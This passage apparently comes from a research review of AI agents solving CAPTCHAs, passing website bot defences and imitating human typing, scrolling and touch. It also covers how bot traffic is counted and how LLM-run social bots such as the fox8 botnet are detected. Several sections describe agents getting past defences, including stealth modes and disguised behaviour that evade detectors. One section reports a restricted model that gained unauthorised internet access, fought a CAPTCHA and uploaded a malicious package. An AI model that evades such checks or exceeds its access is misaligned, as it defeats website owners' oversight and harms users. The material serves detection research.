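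Other puzzles require an exact count, such as the number of holes in a set of shapes. An agent that identifies almost everything in the picture correctly still fails if it misses one hole.

The fourth proposed advantage is keeping track of changes. To say which face of a die ends up on top after it rolls along a path, the visitor has to work out the die's orientation after every step, and a mistake at one step carries through to the rest.

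Finally, people turn a decision into the right movement. In one jigsaw puzzle, the agent looked at the pieces but pressed "Submit" at the sixth step without dragging any of them.

Some of these weaknesses may lie in the software around the model. Three agent programs running the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 0%, 1.5% and 4.4% of the puzzles. Liu and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Flash a hint for each type of puzzle, written by another model that had read the puzzle's code. Its score rose from 15% to 100% on a puzzle in which the visitor must click red dots as they appear. That type accounts for the entire rise in its overall score, from 3.2% to 6.4%.

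The researchers kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of its trial puzzles and people solved more than 90%. A website would sensibly choose its puzzles in the same way. But because of this selection, the low scores show only that people can still find puzzles on which these models fail, not that people have five lasting advantages.

### Clutter and recorded movements

A model that solves a puzzle on a clean test page may fail on an ordinary website. Song and colleagues tested eight models on ten types of puzzle while changing one condition at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on clean pages, at 90%, and was one of four models that read distorted text perfectly.

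| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Same types, clean page |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant or misleading content around the puzzle | 79% | 90% |
| Harder versions of five types | 62% | 98% |
| Eight types in which the recorded actions must also fit the answer | 24% | 88% |

GPT-5.4 scored 70% overall both with and without clutter, so clutter alone is not a dependable defence. Checking the recorded clicks and drags lowered scores far more. The highest score with that check was 45%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

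The 24% does not mean that Claude Opus 4.6 suddenly misunderstood the puzzles. It may have found the right answer and then clicked or dragged in a way that broke the rules Song and colleagues had set for a valid solution. A developer might fix some of these failures without a better model. (Many websites also watch the visitor's browser without setting a puzzle at all.)

### How long a redesign lasts

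Wang and colleagues tried to make one of the easy types harder. The original task was to choose the picture with the right animal. In the new version, the visitor had to click within 15 pixels of each of the animal's visible eyes. The GPT and Gemini models' scores fell from above 90% to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 23.3%, which by the researchers' formula gives it a 55% chance of passing within three tries.

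*COGNITION* also recommended puzzles that require exact placement, because models had failed on these however the researchers worded the instructions. This advice was soon out of date. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) made new puzzles of the same types, tested later models on them in September 2026, and trained a small open model on such puzzles. The table covers the six types on which models had averaged below 20% in *COGNITION*.

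| Task | GPT-5 in *COGNITION* | Best commercial model in *CaptchaArena* | Small trained model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click icons in order | 10% | 81.5% | 90.1% | 97.5% |
| Put a dot at the end of a path | 15% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 100% |
| Match a rotation | 0% | 70% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Click the largest region | 20% | 37.5% | 60.6% | 97.5% |
| Select squares with an object | 30% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 73.5% |
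| Add up dice | 0% | 22.5% | 7.3% | 83% |

The two studies use different puzzles and interfaces, so small differences in scores mean little. But GPT-5.4, released about three months after the first version of *COGNITION*, scored 81.5% on clicking in order and 88.5% on placing a dot. Models still fail the last two types, but so do many people. The human figures come from only two annotators.

Training raised the small model's average score across all 20 CAPTCHA types from 11.4% to 71.7%. Part of this gain came from learning to press the "Submit" button. Before training, the model usually failed to press it and scored close to zero on every type that required it.

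Better software around a model can also help it solve CAPTCHAs. In *CaptchaAgent*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models list the objects in a puzzle and their relations before acting, and check the result. Three models solved about 46% of the puzzles this way, up from 20% to 25% with a standard agent program. The researchers conclude that adding objects to a puzzle is unlikely to protect it for long, while exact counting, fine geometry and ordered steps are still difficult for models.

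Changing the images regularly may not help much either. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a solver that learns from use and reached 85.4% on 16 classes of images. In a simulated year, the website changed its images every month to defeat the solver's fast image detector. The solver recovered every time, according to the abstract, which is reproduced in Schneier's *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (2026). A real website could also change the task itself, which might slow the recovery.

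Evidence on the newest models is thinner and mixed. Lausson (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, an online game of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs that include parking a car and drawing a perfect circle. But the game is entertainment, and no website relies on its levels to keep bots out.

The same month, Anthropic published the transcript of a security test in which its restricted model Mythos 5 had gained unauthorised access to the internet. The model tried to open an account on PyPI, a public library of software, and ran into a CAPTCHA. Its attempts to get past the CAPTCHA fill hundreds of the transcript's 1,022 pages, according to *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026). *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes one puzzle in which the model had to find the shape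 that didn't match the others and kept rechecking the pictures until the puzzle expired. Mythos 5 still uploaded a malicious package, according to *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (Slashdot, 2026).

Neither case gives a success rate, and there is no published test of either model on the 27 new types. The new types also have not been shown to stop real attackers. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) classes such reasoning puzzles as laboratory designs, not yet as working defences.

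### What harder puzzles ask of people

The participants who scored 98.8% on the new puzzles had a background in computer science and no time limit. Liu and colleagues also tested eight people without that background, who solved 85.2% of the puzzles. A website that treated one failure as proof of a bot would wrongly flag people like these about 15% of the time. The oldest participant, who was in their eighties, solved 18 of the 27 puzzles.

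Eight people are too few to estimate the rate for a population, and the researchers do not state whether any of them had a disability. A blind visitor cannot solve a puzzle whose shape appears only in motion, and someone with a tremor may be unable to drag a jigsaw piece or hit a red dot in time. The moving jigsaw also loads about 9 megabytes of images, which takes a long time on a slow connection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs can burden disabled users disproportionately, and suggest offering alternatives. But a website cannot know in advance who needs an easier alternative, so bots can request it too.

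Sun and colleagues recommend measuring how much effort a puzzle takes people as well as how often machines solve it, and retiring puzzles once models catch up. The new puzzles took the computer-science group 31 seconds on average. If a solving service charges 1 cent for a puzzle that takes its workers 15 seconds, it could offer these for about 2 cents, while every legitimate visitor would spend the same half-minute unpaid.

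## Tests of bot detection on websites, and counts of automated traffic

Puzzles drive customers away, so many websites now show one only when a visit looks suspicious. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows no puzzles. It runs in the background and gives the site a score between 0 and 1 for each visit, and the site decides what to do with visitors who score below a threshold, 0.5 by default. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) searched the front pages of 350,174 popular websites for four widely used bot defences. It found at least one on 35,786 sites, and reCAPTCHA v3 accounted for 67% of detections. The true numbers must be higher, because many sites put such defences only on their sign-up and login pages.

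### What a website can inspect

A website receives a visitor's internet address before the page loads. The address shows what kind of network the visitor is using, such as a home broadband provider or a data centre, and commercial lists record which addresses have a history of abuse. Few people browse from a data centre, so visits from one look suspicious. But bot operators can rent home connections, and a bot running on somebody's own laptop has that person's address.

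An encrypted connection begins with a handshake, in which the visitor's software sends an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods and options it supports. The contents and order of the list vary from program to program, so a short code computed from it can often identify the software. If a visitor's requests carry Firefox's name but the handshake is typical of a programming library, the visitor is probably a script. A web agent that controls a real copy of Chrome produces Chrome's handshake.

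Once the page has loaded, its code can read the browser's traits, such as its version, screen size, fonts and number of processor cores. Every request also carries headers, short lines that give details such as the browser's name and preferred language. A bot can easily fake any one trait, but the false value may contradict another trait it left unchanged.

The page can also record the timing of each key press, the length and speed of each scroll, and the path of the mouse. This behavioural evidence takes longest to collect, and some of it will be missing if the visitor leaves quickly.

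### Six agents on decoy sites

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, built ten decoy websites, one undefended and nine with different defences. These included reCAPTCHA v3, a CAPTCHA from the company Prosopo, a computing task that slows bots down, and two products from Cloudflare, a large web security company. Two sites combined several defences. Six web agents and six older tools tried to reach each page and submit a form. The researchers collected 1,383 usable visits in January and February 2026.

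Two agents passed all nine defences: OpenClaw, which is open-source, and Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three of the six agents passed the combination of free, open-source defences in at least one configuration, and five passed the combination built on Cloudflare's products. The results show whether an agent passed, not how often. Claude for Chrome also refused to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA in 20 separate attempts.

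Some older tools also got through. Scripts that control a browser without an LLM passed reCAPTCHA v3, and one of Cloudflare's defences let in simple download programs that gave their own names in their request headers. The researchers found that this defence blocked only traffic from known data centres, whereas their own visits came from a university.

They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify the tool behind each visit or recognise a human visitor. It was right 59.6% of the time using only the internet address, 45.4% using only the handshake, and 93.1% using only browser traits. Using all three, it was right 99.3% of the time, without any data on behaviour. Agents that run on their provider's computers were the easiest to identify. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, always had the same unusual screen size and 13 processor cores, and its handshake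 alone was enough to identify it.

The evidence about people is much thinner. The researchers made all 40 human visits themselves, from two laptops running Linux. The classifier did well on these visits, but it could have got them all wrong and still been 97% accurate overall, because they made up only about 3% of the data. Forty visits from two laptops can't show how often it would wrongly flag members of the public, who use old phones, office networks, privacy extensions and screen readers.

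One advantage of using the researchers' laptops for both people and agents was that the classifier could not have distinguished the locally run agents from people by machine or internet address alone. It must have detected traces of the agents themselves.

Several agents offer a stealth mode that is supposed to hide automation, but it often made them easier to spot. The cloud version of an agent called Browser Use passed reCAPTCHA v3 and one of Cloudflare's defences in its ordinary mode but failed both in stealth mode. In stealth mode, 98% of its visits came from IP addresses with a reputation for abuse, against 2% in ordinary mode. The researchers could not tell whether this was a mistake by the company. Another agent, Crawl4AI, changed only some browser traits in stealth mode, producing combinations that real browsers rarely have. A different disguise helped Crawl4AI get past a combination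 of Cloudflare defences that had stopped its ordinary version.

### How agents type, scroll and click

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, recorded the behaviour and browser traits of seven web agents and 56 recruited students. Each agent made 1,000 visits to a decoy site, where it booked a flight, shopped or wrote a forum post. The students did the same tasks on their own computers.

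The agents clicked, typed and scrolled very differently from the students. Before a click, their mouse pointers jumped to the target without crossing the space between. Some agents filled a text field all at once, and those that pressed keys mostly did so a few milliseconds apart. Students typed far more slowly and less evenly, and they often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. They also scrolled more continuously than the agents, whose pages moved in jumps.

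The researchers scored their classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of each kind of visit that a classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. A classifier that used only browser traits scored 0.82, one that used only behaviour scored 0.999, and one that used both scored 1.

Behaviour identified bots less reliably on unfamiliar pages. When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding browser traits brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. A company that sells bot detection to thousands of websites faces this problem constantly, because it cannot collect labelled examples for every page.

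The classifier also needed time to reach its best score, about three minutes using behaviour alone and about one minute using both kinds of evidence. That may be soon enough to stop a purchase, but a bot that tries one stolen password and leaves gives the classifier only a few seconds of behaviour to analyse.

Some human behaviour also resembles that of the agents. Password managers and some dictation software fill a field all at once, and a person who navigates by keyboard may never move the mouse. The researchers acknowledge that their sample of students does not cover the full range of human behaviour.

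The researchers also compared their classifier with Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots. Their classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's tools fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's own directory of registered bots. The comparison favours the researchers' classifier, because it had trained on hundreds of labelled visits from each of these agents. Cloudflare's free tools mainly block crawlers (programs that collect pages in bulk) and other AI bots from a known list, and the test did not cover the company's paid service. Still, the test shows that website owners should not expect the free tools to stop an agent that does not identify itself.

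### The disagreement about browser traits

Fayolle and colleagues identified nearly every tool from its browser traits, while Wang and colleagues concluded that such traits are not enough. A third study, *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain the difference. It compared six agents with 30 people and three traditional crawlers, using 30 visits from each agent and crawler.

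| Evidence used | Fayolle and colleagues, accuracy | Wang and colleagues, F1 | Kang and colleagues, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | 59.6% | – | – |
| Handshake | 45.4% | – | 76.7% |
| Headers | (with browser traits) | – | 82.0% |
| Browser traits | 93.1% | 0.82 | – |
| Behaviour | – | 0.999 | 100% |
| Everything collected | 99.3% | 1.00 | 100% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because each study tried to distinguish a different set of tools and collected different details. Most of the classifier's mistakes with browser traits in *FP-Agent* came from confusing one agent with another, which doesn't matter to a website operator who only wants to know whether a visitor is a person. Three of the agents controlled ordinary browsers and had identical traits when they ran on the same Mac, so the classifier gave all three the same label. None of the students' browsers matched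 an agent's.

Even so, browser traits may separate people from agents less well outside the laboratory. The students used their own computers and the agents used the researchers', so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the researchers' equipment. An agent working in a student's own browser would have many of the same browser traits as that student. Wang and colleagues warn that this overlap may well occur in practice.

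Kang and colleagues had a similar problem, because all 30 participants used one researcher's laptop to keep their own internet addresses private. Using the handshake alone, their detector identified the human visits with an F1 score of 0.97. The score fell to 0.84 when the researchers removed the features most likely to reveal a particular machine or network, so part of the original success probably came from recognising the laptop.

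Behaviour depends less on whose computer is being used than network handshakes and headers do, so it is better evidence that today's agents differ from people. Handshakes and headers never correctly identified the agent running on Google's Gemini, because its connections were almost the same as those of the agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, but mouse movements and key presses differed enough to tell all three apart.

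### Why a detectable agent still gets through

The researchers' classifiers had an easier task than a website does, because they only had to choose among tools they had been trained on. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on unfamiliar LLMs, although its task was to identify the LLM behind an agent, not to tell agents from people. When the classifier was trained on all 14 LLMs, its F1 score for a single LLM was as high as 0.96. When the researchers left one LLM out of the training and tested whether the classifier could flag it as unknown, the AUROC was usually above 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. On three of the four sets of tasks, the classifier did worse than chance at flagging the LLM that had been easiest to identify.

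A website also has to avoid turning away customers. In the earlier example of a platform where one account in 1,000 is a bot, 83% of the flags would be correct only if the false-alarm rate was about 0.02%. Showing that a detector's rate is that low would take a test on roughly 15,000 human visits with no false alarms. The test data in *FP-Agent* contained only about 110 human visits, and even a perfect result on those would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 3%. A site that does not know its false-alarm rate has good reason to set a lenient pass mark.

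Ousat and colleagues tested eight web agents against deployed defences and found that the verdicts depended more on the state of an agent's browser and account than on how human its behaviour was. Such a defence can stop an anonymous bot in a fresh browser but let through an agent in somebody's everyday browser. In the same tests, commercial solving services got past every defence that set puzzles, but they got past reCAPTCHA v3 only 23% of the time.

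And some websites do not want to block agents. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) argues that two decades of defences assumed every visitor was either a person or a bot. An agent that buys a train ticket for its owner is software, but it is also a customer. Blocking it would cost the railway a sale, while letting every agent in would also admit ticket scalpers. Telling agents from people does not settle which of them to admit. (Some agents sign their requests so that sites can recognise them, but a fraudster's agent has no reason to do so.)

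### A benchmark from a company in the business

Companies that sell bot detection also publish comparisons. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five products, including the company's own, Proof of Human. Scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents filled in forms, answered a survey and took a psychological test. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, and Proof of Human came first.

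The company chose the tasks, the bots and the rules for counting a detection, and it has a product to sell. Each product faced 150 bot visits, but only ten for each pairing of a task with a type of bot. If a product caught five out of ten, its true rate for that pairing could be from about 20% to 80%. For hCaptcha, one of the rival products, the company counted a visit as detected whenever hCaptcha set a puzzle and the bot did not solve it. Many of the agents declined to try the puzzles, so a bot built for fraud might have done better.

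The benchmark also included no human visitors, as Roundtable acknowledges, so a product that flagged every visit would have scored 100%. The three products that examine behaviour did better than the two that rely mainly on the device and network, which fits the findings of *FP-Agent*. But Roundtable counts reCAPTCHA v3 among the three, and in the tests by Ousat and colleagues that product's verdicts mostly followed the browser and account. The five products also differ in many other ways, so the benchmark can't show that examining behaviour led to the better scores.

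### Whether these signals will last

The agents in these studies are mostly commercial or open-source products for people who want errands done. Wang and colleagues found no sign that the agents actively evaded detection in their default form. Their makers have little reason to simulate mouse movement when the software can click without it, but a fraudster might have a reason to. An agent's behaviour can also change with its instructions. When the forum task called for typing, one agent switched from filling the field directly to pressing keys, although less than a millisecond apart.

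Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Test on Screen*, tested deliberate imitation of human touch on phones. Unmodified agents swiped in straight lines, tapped for almost no time and paused while the model computed, typically for 5 to 10 seconds with one agent and 50 to 80 with another. The researchers then changed the agents' touches in several ways to make them look more human.

Disguising the agent's behaviour made simple checks on one feature much less accurate. In social-media apps, the accuracy of a check on the pauses between actions fell from 88% to 53%, where guessing would give 50%, and the accuracy of a check on the length of taps fell from almost 100% to 63%. Detectors that had learned to weigh 24 features together lost much less accuracy. Making the agent's swipes more human-like lowered the accuracy of the stronger detector only from 100% to 94.5%. One disguise made the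 agent's swipes easier to recognise, because the extra movements that hid the pauses were repetitive.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents can imitate people well without doing their tasks worse. Their results support this for agents facing simple checks, but much less for agents facing trained detectors. However, Ousat and colleagues report that in older work, a team trained software on reCAPTCHA v3's own scores over months of real visits until it evaded detection up to 99.6% of the time.

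Defenders can also adapt. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between an agent's actions, their classifier became much less accurate, but it largely recovered after they retrained it on delayed visits. Retraining took seconds, but it requires labelled examples of the new behaviour, which are hard for a website to get. The classifier also fell to near chance when the same LLMs ran inside different agent software, and it recovered to between 0.74 and 0.81 only after training on examples from both programs. Defenders would have no examples from a criminal group's private software, at least until somebody caught it by other means.

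Some of the current signals will probably fade even if nobody tries to evade detection. Faster models will shorten the pauses, and the products change anyway, as Fayolle and colleagues noticed with several tools during their four-month study. Software could in principle produce a mouse path that a person could have made, but it would also have to get the typing, scrolling and timing right for as long as the site keeps recording.

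Websites could respond by recording behaviour for longer. Cloudflare's Precursor system, which *Proof-of-Agentness* describes, analyses how a visitor interacts with a site throughout the session. But websites that rely more on behaviour to catch bots will also collect more data that could identify their human visitors. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 internet users in which browsing habits alone removed 78% to 85% of people's anonymity within the first minute of a new browsing session.

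### How much traffic is automated

Researchers running an experiment know which visits come from bots, but companies that publish figures for the whole web have to rely on their own detectors. Thales (2026), a technology company that sells such detectors, reports that bots now account for most web traffic and that it blocked 17.2 trillion bot requests in 2025. Other companies count different things.

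| Company | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Thales | Automated share of web traffic, 2025 | 53% |
| Thales | "Bad bots" as a share of web traffic, 2025 | 40% |
| Cloudflare | Bots' share of requests for web pages, 2026 | About 57.5% |
| Cloudflare | AI bots' share of requests for web pages, 2025 | 8.7% |
| Akamai | AI bots' share of bot traffic on its platform, 2025 report | Nearly 1% |
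| HUMAN Security | Growth of AI-driven traffic during 2025 | Nearly threefold |

The 53% figure appears in Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*. The 57.5% figure comes second-hand from Prophaze, another security company, and the 8.7% figure comes from the citations in *FP-Agent*. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, attributes the rise in AI bots on its platform to widespread scraping, the bulk copying of content.

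Thales classifies bots by what they do. Good bots carry out legitimate or useful tasks, and bad bots carry out malicious, abusive or deceptive ones, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. Thales now treats AI agents as a third category. None of these categories depends on whether a bot passes for a person, so a crude script that guesses passwords and a bot that carefully imitates a customer both count as bad bots.

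HUMAN Security, which also sells bot detection, counts any interaction generated by or on behalf of an AI system. According to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, this includes crawlers that collect training data, programs that fetch prices, and agents. Traffic from agents grew the most but remained a tiny percentage of the total. In *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet*, on the company's blog, Edwards (2026) reports its estimate that automated traffic is growing eight times faster than human traffic.

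People can easily forget these definitions when they repeat the figures. The IET introduced Thales's findings by claiming that AI-driven automation outpaces human activity, but the 53% covers all automated traffic, most of which may involve no AI. Researchers make mistakes too. *FP-Agent* describes 38.7% in one place as the share of the top million websites that AI bots visited in 2024, and in another as AI bots' share of all web traffic. Fayolle and colleagues cite Thales's 2025 report, which covers traffic in 2024, for a bad-bot share of about 14%, but the IET gives Thales's figure for that year as 37%.

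Even an accurate count of requests would be of little use for measuring bots that pass for people, because the bots that send the most requests have little need to pass for people. Suppose 1,000 people each load 50 pages of a shop's website in a day, and one scraper loads 60,000. Bots account for 55% of the requests, although there is only one bot and it may not be posing as a person. If a fraudster also runs 50 fake customers who load 20 pages each, they add 1,000 requests, less than 1% of the total. A bot running a romance scam would add even fewer.

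Fayolle and colleagues' decoy sites received some of this everyday traffic. In more than three months when no tests were running, the uninvited visitors were mostly search engines, crawlers and security scanners. Most did not run the page's code, which an ordinary browser would do, and none clearly matched any of the six agents. The sites had no real customers or accounts to attract a fraudster, so these results are weak evidence of the traffic a bank or a dating site would receive.

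The most serious error in these counts comes from bots that pass for people. As Fortune (2026) points out, detection systems can count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature. A bot that passes for a person is therefore included in the 47% of traffic that Thales classes as human. If bots became better at passing for people and nothing else changed, the reported share of bots would fall. False alarms, in which people are counted as bots, raise that share. The published figures don't include the error rates needed to correct for either error.

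The Thales report counts only the bots that detectors identified. TechRadar wrote in its headline about the report that the challenge is no longer identifying bots but understanding what they are doing, which may be true of the bots in the count. To estimate how many bots it had missed, a company would need to check independently whether people or bots made a random sample of the visits it had classified as human.

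## AI-run accounts on social networks and in surveys

Website traffic counts miss bots that pass for people, but on social networks these bots leave public posts that researchers outside the platform can read. In 2023, two such researchers found more than a thousand Twitter bots that appeared to be using ChatGPT.

### A botnet that posted its own refusals

When ChatGPT refused a request in 2023, its answer often contained the words "as an AI language model". A bot that posts whatever the model returns will occasionally post such a refusal. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand, and 76 seemed to belong to people quoting ChatGPT or sharing its output, so most of the 9,112 were probably not bots.

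Some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 linked to at least one of them, and the researchers named this group fox8 after one of the sites, fox8.news. All three addresses were registered within two days in February 2023. The sites took their articles from established media and urged visitors to install suspicious software.

The individual profiles looked ordinary. Most were over seven years old, and they averaged 74 followers and 150 tweets. They mixed original posts with replies and reposts, and many showed selfies that the operator had taken from other websites. The accounts looked stranger as a group. Each followed about 13 of the others, and fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to reply to one another as were the other accounts that had posted the phrase.

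Botometer, which Menczer's own group at Indiana University runs, scores an account from 0 to 5 based on over 1,000 features of its profile, posts and contacts. With a cut-off of 2.5, it caught almost none of the fox8 bots. The group had trained it before ChatGPT came out.

Detectors of AI-written text did little better. GPTZero rated nearly all the bots' text as human. OpenAI's own classifier, which the company later withdrew as unreliable, showed some promise when the researchers scored each tweet separately and averaged the results. The bots averaged 57.7 out of 100, and a set of human accounts averaged 48.6. A cut-off of 52.7 separated the two groups best and gave an F1 score of 0.84.

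The researchers then applied the same cut-off to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815 (41%). They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that seemed suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier scored even "thank you" and "amen" above 60. Half the accounts in the first test were bots, but such bots were probably rare on Twitter as a whole, so most of the 815 flags must have been false alarms.

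### Counting generated faces and generated text

The discovery of fox8 showed that such bots exist, but not how common they are. Researchers have better estimates of how common AI-generated profile pictures are. In *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) sampled 254,275 accounts that tweeted on 1 June 2023. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator that includes StyleGAN2, put the eyes in the same place in every face, so the researchers looked for profile pictures with eyes in that position and checked the candidates by hand.

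They estimate that between 0.021% and 0.044% of active accounts had a GAN face. That is roughly 50 to 110 accounts in the sample, and about 10,000 active accounts a day across the platform. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024) found a similar share, 0.052%, among nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures.

Neither figure measures the share of bots, because a person can run an account with a generated face and a bot can use a stolen photograph, as the fox8 bots did. Yang and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because their method can miss faces from more advanced generators, which may not put the eyes in a fixed place.

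*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) gives a more recent estimate for text, based on comments from 51 large Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. The researchers used Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that compares a text's probability under a small language model with that of slightly altered versions. They kept only comments of at least 250 tokens, 9 million of 38 million, and counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector put the probability of that at 99% or more.

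By this strict standard, few comments overall counted as machine-written. The highest monthly shares were 8.5% in a community for teenagers in February 2023, 7.7% in one for men's fashion and 6.3% in one for science questions. In the main politics community, the share never went above 1.3%.

These figures also measure AI-generated text, whether or not a bot posted it. La Cava and colleagues attribute the high share among teenagers partly to curiosity about new tools, so many of the comments may have come from real teenagers who pasted in an answer from ChatGPT. A successful deception can also be too small to show up in such figures. The five discussion communities in the study, which include r/changemyview, produced about 40,000 long comments a month. The University of Zurich's bots posted roughly 400 comments a month on r/changemyview. Even if all of these had been long enough to count and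 the detector had caught every one, they would have made up only about 1% of the total.

All these estimates stop at 2024 or earlier, partly because platforms have restricted access to their data. According to *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026), the public was making about 520 Botometer checks a day in June 2023, but none by early July, after Twitter had tightened access. Botometer returned in September 2024, but only provided past scores.

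### Careless bots are the ones researchers find

The fox8 operator could have avoided discovery by filtering out any post containing the words "AI language model". Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg" because other operators may be less careless. They are probably right that there were more such bots, but they can't tell from their search how many. If half of all operators were this careless, 1,140 discovered bots would imply about 2,300 in total, and if one in a hundred were, the total would be 114,000.

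The tweets in which fox8 bots revealed themselves are also an unrepresentative sample of what they posted. Of the 1,205 recent ones, 81% were refusals to write something harmful or hateful. ChatGPT answered harmless requests without refusing, so those posts didn't reveal the bots, and the 81% figure doesn't show that the bots mostly posted abuse. If an operator used an open model without such safeguards, its bots would not post these refusals at all.

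Other detection methods miss different bots. Elmas analysed 1.18 million checks that the public ran on Botometer between 2020 and 2023. The checked accounts had a median of 591 followers, compared with 154 for a background sample of Twitter users, and were about twice as old. People check accounts they notice, and a typical fox8 bot was less visible than the accounts they checked. Accounts that many people suspected did have higher bot scores and were more likely to be removed from the platform, so public suspicion is far from random. But the bot scores came from Botometer, which had missed fox8.

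Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, studied 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had recognised as bots and rated by replying "good bot" or "bad bot". The number of active bots in this group peaked around the COVID-19 pandemic and has fallen since early 2022. This decline doesn't show that bots posing as people are disappearing from Reddit, because the data included only accounts with at least ten votes, and most of those were long-lived and openly automated, such as moderation tools and joke bots. The researchers expect that covert bots often delete their accounts before they collect ten votes.

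### What a detector can examine

Social bot detectors can examine an account's text, history or contacts. Some text detectors, such as Fast-DetectGPT, need no examples of bots, while others learn from messages labelled as human or machine. Either kind can score every post by an account and average the results.

Account history includes an account's age, how many followers it has gained and how much of its profile the owner has filled in. An operator can quickly rewrite a post but cannot change the date an account was opened, so the usual workaround is to buy an old account.

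Detectors that examine an account's contacts (the accounts it follows or replies to) often use a graph neural network. The network describes each account with a list of numbers, then updates each list using the lists of that account's contacts. After two rounds, an account's list also reflects its contacts' contacts. An account with an ordinary profile may then stand out because all the accounts around it look suspicious.

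### Messages in matched pairs

Text detectors need realistic examples of bot messages, but few confirmed ones exist. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) created their own by having LLMs imitate real Reddit and Telegram users. For each real message, a model wrote what the same user might have posted at that point in the discussion. This produced 263,594 pairs of human and machine messages in 17 languages. A detector cannot rely on topic or length to tell the messages in a pair apart, because both reply to the same thread and have similar lengths.

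Detectors that need no training scored AUROCs of only 0.65 to 0.68 on these pairs. The researchers' three best detectors, which were trained on other users' pairs, reached 0.96 to 0.97. On single posts from the fox8 data, those three scored 0.71 to 0.72, while the other detectors in the comparison scored 0.54 to 0.62.

An AUROC of 0.72 on a single short tweet is useful if the platform can average over many tweets. The detectors may recognise machine text better than this figure suggests, because Yang and Menczer could not guarantee that ChatGPT had written everything the fox8 bots posted. But the fall from 0.97 is large, considering that the fox8 operator had not tried to evade these detectors.

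A multilingual version of Fast-DetectGPT, the tool behind the Reddit estimate, had an AUROC of only 0.54 on the fox8 posts, so nobody can use the same method to count machine-written tweets. This result does not invalidate the Reddit estimate, which left out short comments because the tool is unreliable on them.

### Account history and its unusual humans

In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) tested how well a detector can identify bots without using the content of their posts. On 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots, a detector that used only account history had an AUROC of 0.977. One that used text from the account's self-description and a single post had an AUROC of 0.830, and combining the two was almost no better than using account history alone.

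Katyal then edited the bots' posts so that they contained about as many links, hashtags and capital letters as people's posts. The text detector's AUROC dropped from 0.84 to 0.79. The history detector's stayed at 0.98, but the edits could not have changed it, because none of its features depends on the text of the posts. The test material also included nothing written by an LLM.

A bigger problem is that the humans in Katyal's data were unusually prominent. Of these, 46% had a verified badge, compared with 0.35% of the background users in Elmas's study. The humans had a geometric mean of about 9,800 followers and the bots about 175 (a geometric mean limits the influence of a few huge accounts). The median background user in Elmas's study had 154 followers, so by follower count ordinary users resemble Katyal's bots more than the humans in the same data.

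The same is true of age. Katyal's bot accounts were about four years old on average and the human accounts between six and seven, but half the accounts in Elmas's background sample were two years old or younger. Most fox8 bots were over seven years old, older than Katyal's average human account. The comparison is rough because the samples come from different years, but it suggests that a detector trained on Katyal's data might flag many newcomers as bots and miss some fox8 bots.

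Katyal acknowledges that the data date from 2017 and 2018, before Twitter sold verification, and that operators can buy aged accounts. A sudden change in an account's posts may still reveal that it was bought, for example if it posts about a hobby for six years and then only about politics for six weeks. Katyal suggests looking for such changes but did not test this.

### Everything at once

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines profile details, posting behaviour and the scores of two AI-text detectors. To measure behaviour, the program writes an account's history as a string of letters, one for each original post, repost or reply, and compresses it like a computer file. Strings from repetitive behaviour compress well.

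TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.5% of accounts in the fox8 data and 97.5% in BotSim-24, a simulated botnet. It was also tested with parts of the evidence removed to see which parts mattered.
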